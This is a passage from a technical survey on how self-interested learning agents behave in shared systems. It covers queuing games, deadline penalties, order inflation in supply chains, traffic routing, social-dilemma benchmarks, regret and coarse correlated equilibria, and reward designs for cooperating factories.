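Gaitonde and Tardos model routers as queues that send data packets to servers. At each step, queue $i$ receives a new packet with probability $\lambda_i$ and sends its oldest packet to a server of its choice. Server $j$ attempts only the oldest packet it receives, and succeeds with probability $\mu_j$. Packets that don't get through return to their queues. Each queue learns only whether its own packet got through.

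With the rates sorted from highest to lowest, a central planner can keep the backlog bounded if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mu_i > \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \quad \text{for every } k .$$

Comparing the totals alone would not be enough, because each queue can use only one server at a time. The two busiest queues, for example, can use at most the two best servers at once.

No-regret queues also keep the expected backlog bounded if this condition would still hold with every service rate halved, so twice the centrally required capacity is enough. Gaitonde and Tardos show this by considering the queues with very old packets over a long period. If a fast server spends much of that period on old packets, the old backlog shrinks. If it doesn't, any queue with old packets could often have used that server, because old packets have priority there. A queue without regret must therefore have cleared about as many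 packets elsewhere. Together, the two cases imply that old packets clear at no less than roughly half of the relevant servers' capacity.

The backlog can keep growing if total capacity is less than double the arrival rate. In the paper's example with ten queues, each queue receives a packet with probability 0.11 per step, one server always succeeds, and the other nine succeed with probability 0.09. If every queue always uses the fast server, each clears an average of 0.10 packets per step. A queue that switched to a slow server would clear only 0.09, so none has regret. But 1.10 packets arrive per step on average and only 1 leaves, so the backlog keeps growing while nine servers stand idle. Total capacity in this example is about 1.65 times the arrival rate, and the ratio approaches 2 with more queues. This closely resembles three factories crowding onto one supplier, although the queues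 are drawn by speed rather than price.

The result also depends on giving old packets priority. If servers pick at random among the packets they receive, no fixed multiple of the required capacity is enough for every system. Many queues with little traffic can occupy the good servers, and a queue with heavy traffic then cannot clear its packets fast enough.

### Patience and small buffers

The factor of 2 partly reflects short-sightedness. A follow-up paper, Gaitonde and Tardos's *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), gives an example with two queues that each receive 0.51 packets per step and two servers with success rates of 1 and 0.49. If both queues always use the fast server, each clears 0.50 packets per step, slightly more than the 0.49 it would clear at the slow server. Neither queue has regret, but the backlog grows because 1.02 packets arrive per step and only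 1 leaves.

If one queue occasionally uses the slow server, both backlogs stay bounded. The other queue then faces less competition and clears its old packets. The first queue now tends to have the older packets, so it gets priority more often when it uses the fast server. It does better in the long run, even though it has regret when measured step by step.

In Gaitonde and Tardos's model, each queue commits to fixed probabilities of using each server, chosen to minimise its own long-run growth given what the others do. Every Nash equilibrium of this game is stable if capacity is $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58, times what a planner needs. No smaller factor works in general. When many identical queues choose at random among equally many identical servers, about 37 per cent of the servers receive nothing in a given step, even if every queue has a packet to send. This capacity is wasted because some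 queues pick the same server, which optimising for the long run does not prevent by itself. The result applies to equilibria and does not establish that learning queues would reach one.

*Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies servers that can each hold one packet until they process it successfully. This makes slow servers much more useful. Suppose a single queue receives packets at a rate of 1/2 per step and every server succeeds with probability 1/3. Without buffers, no number of such servers is enough, because the queue can use only one per step. With buffers, two are enough if the queue alternates between them. Each server has two steps to finish a packet before the queue tries to send it another, so it is free again with probability 5/9, which is higher than the arrival rate.

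If every queue's arrival rate is below 1/2, Abel and colleagues prove that total capacity of three times total arrivals keeps no-regret queues stable, even if servers choose at random among packets that arrive together. They also show that a guarantee requires a factor of at least 2. Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, have since closed this gap. If no queue's arrival rate exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$, the exact factor is

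$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda_{\max}} .$$

It equals 2 when the busiest queue receives a packet every other step, 1.11 when it receives one every ten steps, and nearly 1 when traffic comes from many small queues. The guarantee holds however the servers choose among packets that arrive together.

The proof combines a bound on the total backlog with a bound on the longest queue. Let $b$ be the fraction of time the least busy server is occupied, and let $\lambda$ and $\mu$ be total arrivals and total capacity. Every server is busy at least that often, so the total backlog changes by at most $\lambda - b\mu$ per step. A queue with a long backlog could have used the least busy server whenever it was free, so if it has no regret, it clears at least $1-b$ packets per step. The longest queue therefore changes by at most $\lambda_{\max} - (1-b)$ per step. Adding $\mu$ times the second bound to the first cancels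 $b$ and leaves $\lambda - (1-\lambda_{\max})\mu$. If this is negative, a weighted sum of the total backlog and the longest queue tends to fall whenever it is large.

The example that proves the factor cannot be smaller has only one queue, so the waste comes from learning rather than competition. With two servers that have success rates of 1/3, alternating between them places a packet in 5/9 of the steps, but a no-regret learner may place one in only half of them, because it sometimes tries a server that is still busy. In general, Palma Foster and Tardos prove that a single no-regret queue achieves at least 77 per cent of the best possible rate. In their simulations of a queue with a constant backlog, EXP3, a standard algorithm, settled close to the worst behaviour the theory allows.

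### Jobs with a deadline

The queues in these models try to clear their packets as quickly as possible. Factories that neglect punctuality have a different incentive, which Baudin and colleagues' model captures more closely. In that model, players benefit from sending work late but incur a penalty if it misses a deadline.

Each period has $L$ time slots, and a single server completes one job per slot. Every player receives one new job per period and chooses the slot $a^i$ at which all its jobs join the queue. If several players choose the same slot, the server takes their jobs in random order. Jobs unfinished at the end of the period return to their owner, who has to send them again in the next period along with the new one. If player $i$ holds $k^i$ jobs, its cost for the period is

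$$k^i (L - a^i) + C \times (\text{expected number of its late jobs}).$$

The first term rewards waiting, because each slot of delay in sending a job saves 1. The second is a penalty of $C$ per late job.

When $C$ is below 1, sending a job one slot earlier always costs more than it can save, so every player waits for the last slot and the server completes only one job per period. With three players and five slots, the backlog grows by two jobs every period, even though the server could have completed all three new jobs with two slots to spare.

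A higher penalty makes lateness rarer but doesn't eliminate it. With three players, one job each, three slots and a penalty of 12, the cheapest plan is to send one job in each of slots 0, 1 and 2. No job is late, and the total cost is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. But each player prefers the later slots. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses slot 0 or slot 1 with equal probability. One job is late when all three choose slot 1, which happens in one period out of eight. Each player's expected cost is 3, so the total is 9 and the price of anarchy is 1.5.

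Raising the penalty to 48 reduces the chance of a late job to 1 in 64. The total cost remains 9 because the players send their jobs earlier, which costs them as much as they save in penalties. Baudin and colleagues prove more generally that if the jobs fit into the period and the penalty is high enough, every Nash equilibrium has a positive chance of a late job, even though any player could make sure its own job is on time by sending it early enough.

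When the jobs outnumber the slots and the penalty is high enough, the only equilibrium is for every player to send everything at the start, so the server works for the whole period and the backlog cannot grow. With $L$ slots and $I$ players, a constant penalty above $(L+I)^2L$ keeps the backlog bounded if players play an equilibrium of each period without looking ahead. For three players and five slots, this threshold is 320 times the cost of waiting one slot. A penalty above the threshold is enough to prove stability, but a much smaller one may also work.

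Baudin and colleagues then replace these players with learners that use an *exponential weights* algorithm. Each learner gives every sending time a weight, which shrinks as the costs it would have incurred by choosing that time add up. It then picks a time with probability proportional to its weight. It keeps separate weights for each number of jobs it may hold. The backlog remains bounded if there are fewer players than slots and the penalty per late job exceeds $4kL$, where $k$ is the total number of jobs in the system and $L$ is the number of slots. With five slots, this threshold is 60 for three jobs and 400 for twenty.

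The paper conjectures that no constant penalty $C$, however large, is enough for these learners. The likely reason is that when a large number $k$ of jobs compete for $L$ slots, sending early improves a job's chance of being on time by only about $L/k$. This reduces its expected penalty by about $CL/k$, which becomes too small to justify the wait as the backlog grows. Players who start with a small backlog and always play an equilibrium never build up such a large one, but learners who are still experimenting can.

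Akatsuka and colleagues' factories are near the low-penalty end of this model, since their profit score contains no charge for lateness. Their bonus is also in one respect a weaker incentive than Baudin and colleagues' penalty, which falls on the owner of each late job. A factory whose orders are late loses a bonus that the other two factories may already have forfeited.

### Ordering more than you need

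When a supplier cannot fill every order, its rule for dividing the supply can encourage buyers to exaggerate their needs. Suppose three factories each need 100 parts, but the supplier can make only 240 and divides them in proportion to the orders.

| Orders from A / B / C | Parts received by A / B / C |
|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 80 / 80 / 80 |
| 143 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 / 70 |
| 143 / 143 / 143 | 80 / 80 / 80 |

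Factory A can get all the parts it needs by ordering 143. If the others do the same, each factory gets 80 again, but the supplier now sees orders for 429 parts when the real need is 300. Each factory again has a reason to order more. The main thing holding them back is the risk that the supplier has enough after all and delivers parts nobody needs.

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) identifies this rationing game as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders fluctuate more than sales. A supplier that treats inflated orders as real demand may build too much capacity, then see orders collapse when the shortage ends.

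The supplier can remove this incentive by offering each factory an equal share and passing on whatever a factory does not want to the others, so that ordering more than one needs brings no advantage. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, show that no rule that encourages honest orders in this way maximises the buyers' total profit, and that in some cases the supplier and the buyers are all better off under a rule that encourages exaggerated orders. One reason is that an equal split takes little account of which buyer would profit most from an extra part.

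Order inflation probably played little part in the factory experiment, because suppliers delay orders but never cut them, a factory pays for every part it orders, and no order to one supplier can exceed 99 parts. Learning agents in a real supply chain might not face these conditions.

### Ten learning cars

Agents can also perform badly on a shared network when their interests hardly conflict. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, for example, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers who travel between the same two places every day and choose between a short route without right of way and a longer route with it. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if all the simulated human drivers take the short route, compared with 65.9 seconds if they all take the long one. Both patterns are equilibria, so drivers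 who have settled on the short route have no reason to leave it.

The team then replaced some of the drivers with learning vehicles, each rewarded for keeping its own trip short. A single learning vehicle quickly found the best route with every algorithm. With ten learning at once, only two of the seven algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, converged, and they needed thousands of simulated days. When training started from the good equilibrium, the average trip for all drivers, human and automated, ended up at 57.4 seconds with IPPO and 54.0 with MAPPO. With the other five, it ended up between 67.0 and 71.8 seconds, 26 to 35 per cent longer than before. Some algorithms had difficulty with as few as four learning vehicles.

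When the human drivers could also adapt, IPPO and MAPPO still converged, but the system moved away from the good equilibrium, and average trips rose to 70.1 seconds with IPPO and 72.3 seconds with MAPPO.

This looks like a failure of learning rather than a social dilemma, because staying on the short route was best for each driver as well as for the group. Training each agent separately doesn't fully explain the failure, since IPPO does that and was one of the two successes. Psarou and colleagues suggest that two of the failures stem from combining neural networks with *off-policy* learning, in which an agent reuses experience from its earlier behaviour. DDPG, the algorithm that trained the factories, has both features. This strengthens the suspicion that poor learning contributed to the factories' low rewards, though it is far from proof.

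In the experiment, a centralised version of IPPO that started from the long-route equilibrium averaged 39.5 seconds, well below the supposed optimum of 53.1. Either a better pattern exists than everyone taking the short route or that measurement is faulty, so the exact size of the losses is uncertain.

### How far spare capacity helps

Enough spare capacity can make competition among queues harmless, but much of it stands idle. On average, at least half of all capacity goes unused at a factor of 2, at least 37 per cent at 1.58 and about 10 per cent at 1.11. Coordination can replace this slack. Palma Foster and Tardos mention an algorithm by Sentenac and colleagues that needs no extra capacity in the model without buffers, but its queues must cooperate, synchronise their actions and share a source of random numbers.

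Even a large capacity surplus does not guarantee on-time delivery. The cheap supplier's weekly capacity is more than twice the average demand, yet the factories still have trouble delivering on time. The queue results concern stability, which means that the backlog stays bounded, as it would even if the chain shipped every order one week late.

If only one day of production counts, the cheap supplier would need to make 300 parts a day in an average week, and 450 in the busiest, to deliver everything on time. The expensive supplier already has that capacity. Buying every part from the expensive supplier would cost the factories an extra 900 in an average week, out of sales of 3,000, and would use less than a tenth of its seven-day capacity. In a real market, the price of fast parts would have to cover the cost of much of that idle capacity.

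Several assumptions of the queue models also fail in a supply chain, most importantly that servers charge nothing. The stability proofs rely on a queue leaving a crowded server once another would clear its packets faster, but a factory leaves the cheap supplier only if the delay costs it more than the difference in price. In the experiment, delay costs it very little, so adding fast but expensive capacity may not change where it orders. Charging factories for the capacity they use would change this comparison.

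Orders also stay with the supplier that accepted them, whereas a rejected packet can try another server at the next step. Feedback is immediate for queues, but a factory may wait days to find out how an order went. Without buffers, the factor of 2 depends on serving the oldest packets first, and suppliers may instead serve their largest customers first. Factories can build up stock ahead of demand, whereas servers cannot process packets before they arrive.

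The results for learning queues assume algorithms with a proven limit on regret. DDPG has no such guarantee, so a factory trained with it could keep choosing the wrong supplier where a no-regret learner would eventually switch.

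## What do individually rewarded learners end up doing?

Learning agents that each pursue their own reward often settle on outcomes that are bad for the group. Which outcome they reach depends on the learning algorithm as well as the rewards.

### Apples and wolves

Leibo and colleagues tested independent learners in two small computer games. In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hitting the other player gives no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

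Each player trained its own deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much long-run reward each action will bring. Players learned to fire more often when apples grew back more slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are close. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the set distance was longer. They learned to cooperate either by meeting first and then hunting, or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other.

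Leibo and colleagues identified which textbook games these were by playing cooperative and aggressive policies that had emerged under different conditions against one another, and using the average rewards as the four payoffs $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. Where Gathering was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack could be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken, depending on the settings.

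The players' behaviour depended on the size of their neural networks as well as on the payoffs. Larger networks made players more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks making the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

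The factories' problem is closer to Wolfpack in this respect, because cooperation is again the harder behaviour to learn.

### An orchard that agents can destroy

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) studies a resource that agents can use up. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so if agents strip a patch bare, no more apples grow there. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and can use a beam to temporarily remove other agents.

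Training in this game typically passes through three phases, according to *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026). At first the agents explore and harvest little. They then become good at picking apples, deplete the orchard and fight over what is left. Later they learn to harvest more sustainably. An experiment stopped in the second phase would look like a tragedy of the commons, although longer training would have led the agents out of it.

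Caftory and colleagues repeated the experiment with two algorithms. With DQN, the agents again depleted the orchard and then gradually recovered. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts an agent's policy in small steps using its latest experience, the agents kept over-harvesting even after prolonged training, across a range of settings. In the standard set-up, each PPO agent trained twice on each batch of 512 steps of experience before collecting a new batch. Its discount factor was 0.99, so it gave considerable weight to future harvests.

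Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO may get stuck because it learns only from recent experience. Once every agent over-harvests, all new experience comes from a depleted orchard, and no agent sees what restraint could achieve. DQN also learns from a store of older experience, which can include steps from before the orchard was depleted. The paper does not test this explanation, which could be done, for example, by giving PPO a similar store.

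The evidence for the difference between the algorithms is thin. The recovery with DQN comes from a single run, and the paper describes the PPO result in words, without giving the agents' returns. DQN also needed many more training steps to reach stable behaviour.

Which algorithm does well appears to depend on the game. The comparison does not show that DQN is generally better for shared goals, and in the traffic simulation by Psarou and colleagues, the only two algorithms that converged were variants of PPO.

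The factories' algorithm, DDPG, also uses stored experience, so with longer training it might in principle recover from a bad phase as DQN did.

### The same learners with own and shared rewards

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, isolated the effect of incentives by changing the rewards and keeping the algorithm the same. In each of nine games, they trained independent PPO agents once on their own rewards and once on a common (team) reward.

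| Game | What cooperation involves | Return with own rewards | Return with a common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking only coins of one's own colour | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Leaving enough apples for regrowth | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | The same, in two rooms with one entrance each | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | The same, in two rooms with two entrances each | 69 | 342 |
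| Clean Up | Cleaning a river so that apples can grow | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Eating mushrooms that reward the others | 232 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | Giving away tokens, which then gain value | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collecting "cooperate" tokens | 144 | 227 |

Agents with their own rewards did worse in all nine games than agents with a common reward. They still earned over 60 per cent as much in Coop Mining and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only about a fifth as much or less in the three Harvest games.

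Clean Up, where individually rewarded agents earned nothing, most resembles the factories' problem because it also has a threshold. At least three agents must clean the river before apples can grow, so cleaning brings no benefit when fewer than three do it. The agents failed even though, with no apples to pick, they gave up no reward by cleaning. The factories have less reason to experiment, since they give up profit on every fast part.

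The Clean Up agents earned 1,780 when each kept part of its own reward and shared the rest, nearly twice as much as with a fully common reward. Guo and colleagues point to two known weaknesses of common rewards: agents find it hard to tell which of their actions earned the reward, and an agent can idle while others work. Because a common reward does not produce the best possible result, the 970 in the table understates how much the individually rewarded agents were losing.

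*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), a newer benchmark of 16 algorithms in 20 games modelled on business relationships, found more cooperation. In five collective-action games, agents trained with ISAC, an independent learning algorithm, settled at 35 to 45 per cent cooperation instead of dropping to zero. They earned 0.6 to 1.3 per cent more than the best policy that repeats the same action throughout. But their rewards included a weighted share of their partners' payoffs, so this result does not show that purely self-interested learners cooperate.

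Pant and Yu also trained agents on their own payoffs alone, in a game modelled on Apple's app store. The best independent learner earned 8.1 per cent more than the best algorithm that pools the agents' information during training. When the agents' rewards included their partners' payoffs, the pooling algorithm led by 1.7 per cent. However, in their summary of this comparison, Pant and Yu give the opposite ranking for agents trained on their own payoffs, so the figures deserve little weight.

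*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SocialJax, varies the hidden rules of Clean Up and Harvest. It does not yet fill the gap, because it tests language models and describes training reinforcement learners for such changing games as an open challenge.

### What learning without regret guarantees

Learners with a proven limit on regret, such as the queues in the previous section, approach a set of outcomes called *coarse correlated equilibria* when they repeatedly play the same one-shot game.

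A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the agents' joint actions from which no agent gains by committing in advance to a single fixed action. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, write the condition as

$$\sum_{a} x(a)\,\bigl[u_i(j, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr] \le 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every action } j .$$

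Here $x(a)$ is the probability of the joint action $a$, $u_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, and $a_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent randomises independently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, their choices can also be linked, as a traffic light links those of drivers at a crossing.

The connection with regret follows directly from the definition. Suppose the agents play $T$ rounds, and let $x(a)$ be the share of rounds in which they played $a$. The left-hand side is then

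$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_i(j, a^t_{-i}) - u_i(a^t)\bigr],$$

which is agent $i$'s average regret about not having always played $j$. If no agent has any average regret in the long run, every one of these inequalities holds in the limit. The guarantee covers the whole record of play. The agents' current actions may keep changing, and the agents need not approach any particular equilibrium in the set.

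In the earlier stag hunt, where each factory moves either 50 parts or none, the coarse correlated equilibria include both good and bad outcomes. Each factory earns 0.67 if none moves and 0.92 if all three do, and both outcomes are equilibria, as is any mixture of the two. Suppose all three move in 30 per cent of weeks and none moves in the rest. Each then earns about 0.74 on average. A factory that never moved would earn 0.67, and one that always moved would earn 0.57, so neither change would increase its earnings. Learning without regret is therefore compatible with any average from 0.67 to 0.92.

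Which of these the factories reach depends on where they start. Moving costs a factory 0.25, but the 0.5 bonus comes only if the other two also move, so moving is worthwhile only if those two move together more than half the time. If they decide independently, each must move more than 71 per cent of the time.

Learners that begin by moving in half of weeks are well below this threshold. The other two factories both move in only a quarter of weeks, so moving earns 0.54 on average and staying earns 0.67. Each factory therefore learns to stay, which makes moving even less attractive to the others. If there were ten factories and all of them had to move, each would have to begin by moving in more than 93 per cent of weeks.

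In this example, the learners end up in the bad equilibrium even though the good one is stable. To reach the good one, they would need a different starting point or some way to explore together.

### When does patience help?

Leibo and colleagues found that agents that discounted the future less were more likely to defect in both of their games, even though such agents also give more weight to the future harm that defection can cause. In Gathering, firing at a rival takes time now but brings extra apples later, so patience made aggression more attractive. When apples were abundant enough, even patient agents did not learn to fire.

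Patience favours cooperation when other agents respond to it. Consider again the factories with a reward that rises steadily with punctuality, where moving a part costs $c = 0.005$ and adds $b \approx 0.0021$ to every factory's reward. Suppose that when one factory moves an extra part, the other two respond by moving $\rho$ extra parts between them in the next week, and nothing changes after that. Moving the part pays if

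$$b - c + \gamma \rho\, b > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma\rho > \frac{c-b}{b} = 1.4 .$$

If the others do not respond, $\rho$ is zero and no discount factor is high enough. If each of them matches the extra part, $\rho$ is 2 and the discount factor must exceed 0.7, the same threshold as for the grim trigger strategy.

Factories that learn independently have difficulty learning to reciprocate. At the start of training their orders are close to random, so moving parts appears to have no effect on what the other factories do. Each factory therefore has reason to stop moving parts before the others learn to reciprocate.

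### Why good equilibria can be hard to find

If learners may end up in a bad equilibrium, a designer might want to compute a better one and steer them towards it. Barman and Ligett proved that in games with many players, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium even slightly better than the worst one. No efficient method can therefore do so for all such games unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result also holds for approximate equilibria.

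The proof starts from a game in which it is hard to tell whether any joint action reaches a target total reward. Barman and Ligett give each player an additional, safe action, and if all players choose it, they are in a poor equilibrium. The rewards are set so that a better equilibrium exists only if some joint action in the original game reaches the target. A method that could detect a better equilibrium could therefore also tell whether the target can be reached.

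Markov games add another difficulty for *stationary* policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is *PPAD-hard*, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general one-shot game, for which no efficient method is known. This is true even with two players who take turns. The proof is complete for equilibria that must hold from every state. For those that need to hold only from the starting state, it relies on an unproven conjecture when the allowed error is a fixed constant.

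The difficulty disappears if policies may also depend on the time step. One can then find an equilibrium for the last step and work backwards. If the agents do not know the rules of the game in advance, they can learn such an equilibrium with an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues. The amount of experience it needs grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but the agents need access to the same random numbers.

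Their proof used turn-taking games, in which only one player acts in each state. The players then have nothing to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to find. This left open whether equilibria are easier to find in simpler games. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls how the state changes. They showed that computing a stationary equilibrium remains PPAD-hard, even if each player has only two actions.

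In the same games, however, learning without regret is computationally efficient. The players use a shared random draw at the start to select a complete policy for each of them, which they follow throughout. This produces a coarse correlated equilibrium, but its recommended actions depend on more than the current state. Farina and colleagues conclude that the hardness comes from requiring those actions to depend only on the current state.

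These are worst-case results. They show that some games defeat every efficient method, and they leave open whether a given supply chain is one of them. The three factories are an easy case in several respects:

- In the simplified week, each factory can move between 0 and 100 parts, which gives about a million joint choices. A computer can list them all and find the best coarse correlated equilibrium with linear programming. Barman and Ligett's result concerns games with so many players that such a list would be impossibly long.
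- The experiment has a fixed end, and the factories' policies can depend on the week, so the hardness of stationary equilibria does not stand in their way.
- Barman and Ligett give an efficient method for approximating the best correlated equilibrium when each player's reward depends only on its own action and a summary of everyone's actions, as in many congestion games. Orders that compete for a supplier's capacity often have roughly this form.

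The full simulation is still difficult because the chain can be in an enormous number of states, which would be a problem for a single planner too. Independent learners may never reach an equilibrium even when it is easy to compute, as the example with 50 parts shows.

### Is it the incentives or the learning?

When a group of learners performs poorly because the agents have not learned well, longer training or better exploration might be enough to fix the problem. But if the incentives are at fault, better algorithms may only make the agents more efficient at defecting.

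A useful first step is to compare the learners with a central planner that maximises their total reward. If the planner earns more, the learners are falling short of the total reward they could earn. But a planner that earns no more may have learned badly, so it helps to check it against a simple search over fixed rules. The 101 constant-action policies in Pant and Yu's benchmark can serve this purpose.

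Agents trained on a team reward are a common substitute for a planner, but they can fail for purely technical reasons. In one of Pant and Yu's games with six agents, three algorithms related to DDPG broke down numerically in all 39 runs with a shared reward, while 35 of 39 runs with private rewards converged. The same breakdown is less likely in the factories, because their rewards are around 1, whereas returns in that game run into the millions.

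The second check is whether a single agent can gain by deviating. The experimenter freezes the other agents' policies and trains one agent afresh. With the others frozen, that agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which is much easier to learn. Doing this from both the learned outcome and the planner's outcome helps to separate the causes:

| One agent gains by leaving the learned outcome | One agent gains by leaving the planner's outcome | Likely cause of the loss |
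|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Incentives: the group is in a bad equilibrium, and the better outcome is unstable |
| No | No | Coordination: both outcomes are stable, and the agents reached the worse one |
| Yes | No | Learning: the agents have not settled, and the better outcome would last if they reached it |
| Yes | Yes | Both: the agents have not settled, and their incentives pull them away from the better outcome |

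If the retrained agent gains, this proves that the outcome is not an equilibrium. A failure to gain is weaker evidence that the outcome is an equilibrium, because the agent may have missed a better policy.

A *Schelling diagram*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the average reward from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for their nine games to show the incentives in more detail, using agents trained on a common reward as the cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as the defectors.

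In six of the games, including all three versions of Harvest, an agent does better by defecting when some of the others defect, but better by cooperating when everyone else cooperates. This suggests the low returns in these games are partly a coordination problem. A single defector in Harvest: Open is enough to cause severe losses, because it takes the last apples in a patch and nothing grows back. In Clean Up, by contrast, an agent does better by not cleaning the river once enough others do. These diagrams compare only two kinds of policy, so a more effective defecting policy might still undermine cooperation where it looks stable.

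### The tests applied to order fulfilment

We can partly diagnose the factories' problem from Akatsuka and colleagues' published figures. The average reward rose from 0.505 to 0.617 with a manager, so a planner could gain at least 0.11 per factory per week.

A rough deviation test is also possible on paper. Suppose a factory ignores the demand forecast and orders 99 cheap parts every week. Even if all three factories did this, the cheap supplier could make the parts within three days, so they would arrive during the week, though often too late for punctual delivery. If the factory starts with no stock and ships back orders at full price, it ships about 98 items a week on average over the year and holds about 44 in stock. Its profit score is then

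$$\frac{980 - 198 - 44 - 400}{300} \approx 1.13,$$

which gives a reward of about 0.56 without a single punctuality bonus. This is more than the trained factories earned with whatever bonuses they received.

The estimate suggests that the factories had not reached an equilibrium and that poor learning accounts for some of their loss. The estimate could change depending on how the simulation counts stock. DDPG also normally adds random noise to an agent's actions during training, and if the reported average of 0.505 includes that noise, the learned policies may have been somewhat better than it suggests.

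Even if the factories learned poorly, they may also have a problem with incentives or coordination. A factory that always buys cheap parts earns more than the trained ones but still does little for punctuality. For the simplified week, the earlier table of rewards for moving 50 parts is a Schelling diagram. It points to a coordination problem if one day of cheap production counts, and to free-riding if two days count. Nobody has drawn the diagram for the full simulation, but the factories that a manager paid could supply its cooperative policies, and the unpaid factories could supply the uncooperative ones.

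*OFCOURSE* (2023) simulates order fulfilment in online retail and includes a comparison close to the planner test. Its agents handle different stages, such as packing, storage and delivery, and learn a joint policy that minimises the total cost of delivering orders within the promised time. The joint policy did better than a combination of policies that were each optimal for one stage.

This shows that the stages depend on one another and that optimising them separately gives a worse overall result, but not that their interests conflict. A warehouse can make choices that are bad for the delivery stage because its local objective leaves out delivery costs, even if everyone belongs to the same company and would willingly follow a better plan. Testing whether self-interest is a further obstacle would require rewarding each stage for its own results and checking whether it gains by abandoning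 the joint policy.

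## Does it help to put the shared target into every agent's reward?

The factories in Akatsuka and colleagues' experiment neglected the shared target even though their rewards already included it. Including the target works only if each factory receives enough of the benefit its orders bring to the whole chain. Designers can arrange this in several ways, but rewards that depend on other agents are harder to learn from, and independent firms have little reason to adopt them.

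### Four reward designs

The simplified week, with a reward that rises steadily with punctuality, is a common test for the different reward designs. Moving a part costs a factory 0.005 and makes one more item punctual, which is worth $v = 0.0063$ to the chain, or 0.0021 to each factory. Since the chain gains more than the move costs, a good reward would give each factory a reason to move parts.

In the table, $p^i$ is the profit part of factory $i$'s reward, $N$ is the number of punctual items in the chain, and $L^i$ is the number of the factory's own late items. $G$ is the group's result (total profit plus $vN$), and $G_{-i}$ is what that result would be without factory $i$. In the last row, $r^i$ is the reward from the first row and $s$ is the share of it that a factory keeps, here 0.4.

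| Design | Reward of factory $i$ | Change in that reward when it moves its first part |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-wide bonus | $p^i + \frac{v}{n} N$ | −0.0029 |
| Penalty for own late orders | $p^i - v L^i$ | −0.0001 |
| Difference reward | $G - G_{-i}$ | +0.0013 |
| Reward mixing | $s\,r^i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r^j$ | +0.0001 |

The chain-wide bonus encourages free-riding, because a factory pays the whole cost of a fast part and keeps a third of the benefit. Tripling the bonus would correct this. The larger bonus costs nothing if it is only a training signal, but if it is real money, someone has to pay three times the original bonus for each item delivered on time, or ten times in a chain of ten factories.

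The penalty covers each factory's own late orders but not the delays it causes the others. Suppose the cheap supplier makes parts in random order and only the first 100 arrive in time. When all 300 orders go to that supplier, a factory that moves one part reduces its own late orders by 0.78 on average and the other two factories' by a combined 0.22. The factory saves 0.0049 in penalties, slightly less than the part costs.

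A higher penalty helps only up to a point. At 0.008 per late order, the factories would each settle on moving about 41 parts. About 78 orders would still be late, even though moving those too would cost less than the penalties. This happens because, as congestion eases, more of the benefit of each move goes to the other factories. By the time only a few orders are late, a factory keeps a third of the benefit, as under the chain-wide bonus.

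A difference reward credits each factory with what it adds to the group's result. If all three factories buy only cheap parts, 100 items are on time. Without the first factory, the other two would still use all of the cheap supplier's first-day capacity, and 100 items would still be on time. The first factory therefore adds nothing, even though about 33 of its own orders are on time. If it moves 50 parts away from the cheap supplier, the chain ships 50 more items on time, worth 0.31, at a cost of 0.25. Its reward rises by 0.06, the same as the group's result, because it cannot change $G_{-i}$, the group's result without it. The drawback is that someone must work out what would have happened without each factory. A simulation can rerun the week, but a real chain would need a reliable model.

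Reward mixing avoids that calculation but requires the factories to know one another's rewards. With $s = 0.4$, a factory bears 0.002 of the cost of a fast part and receives 0.0021 in benefits, so moving the part is only just worthwhile.

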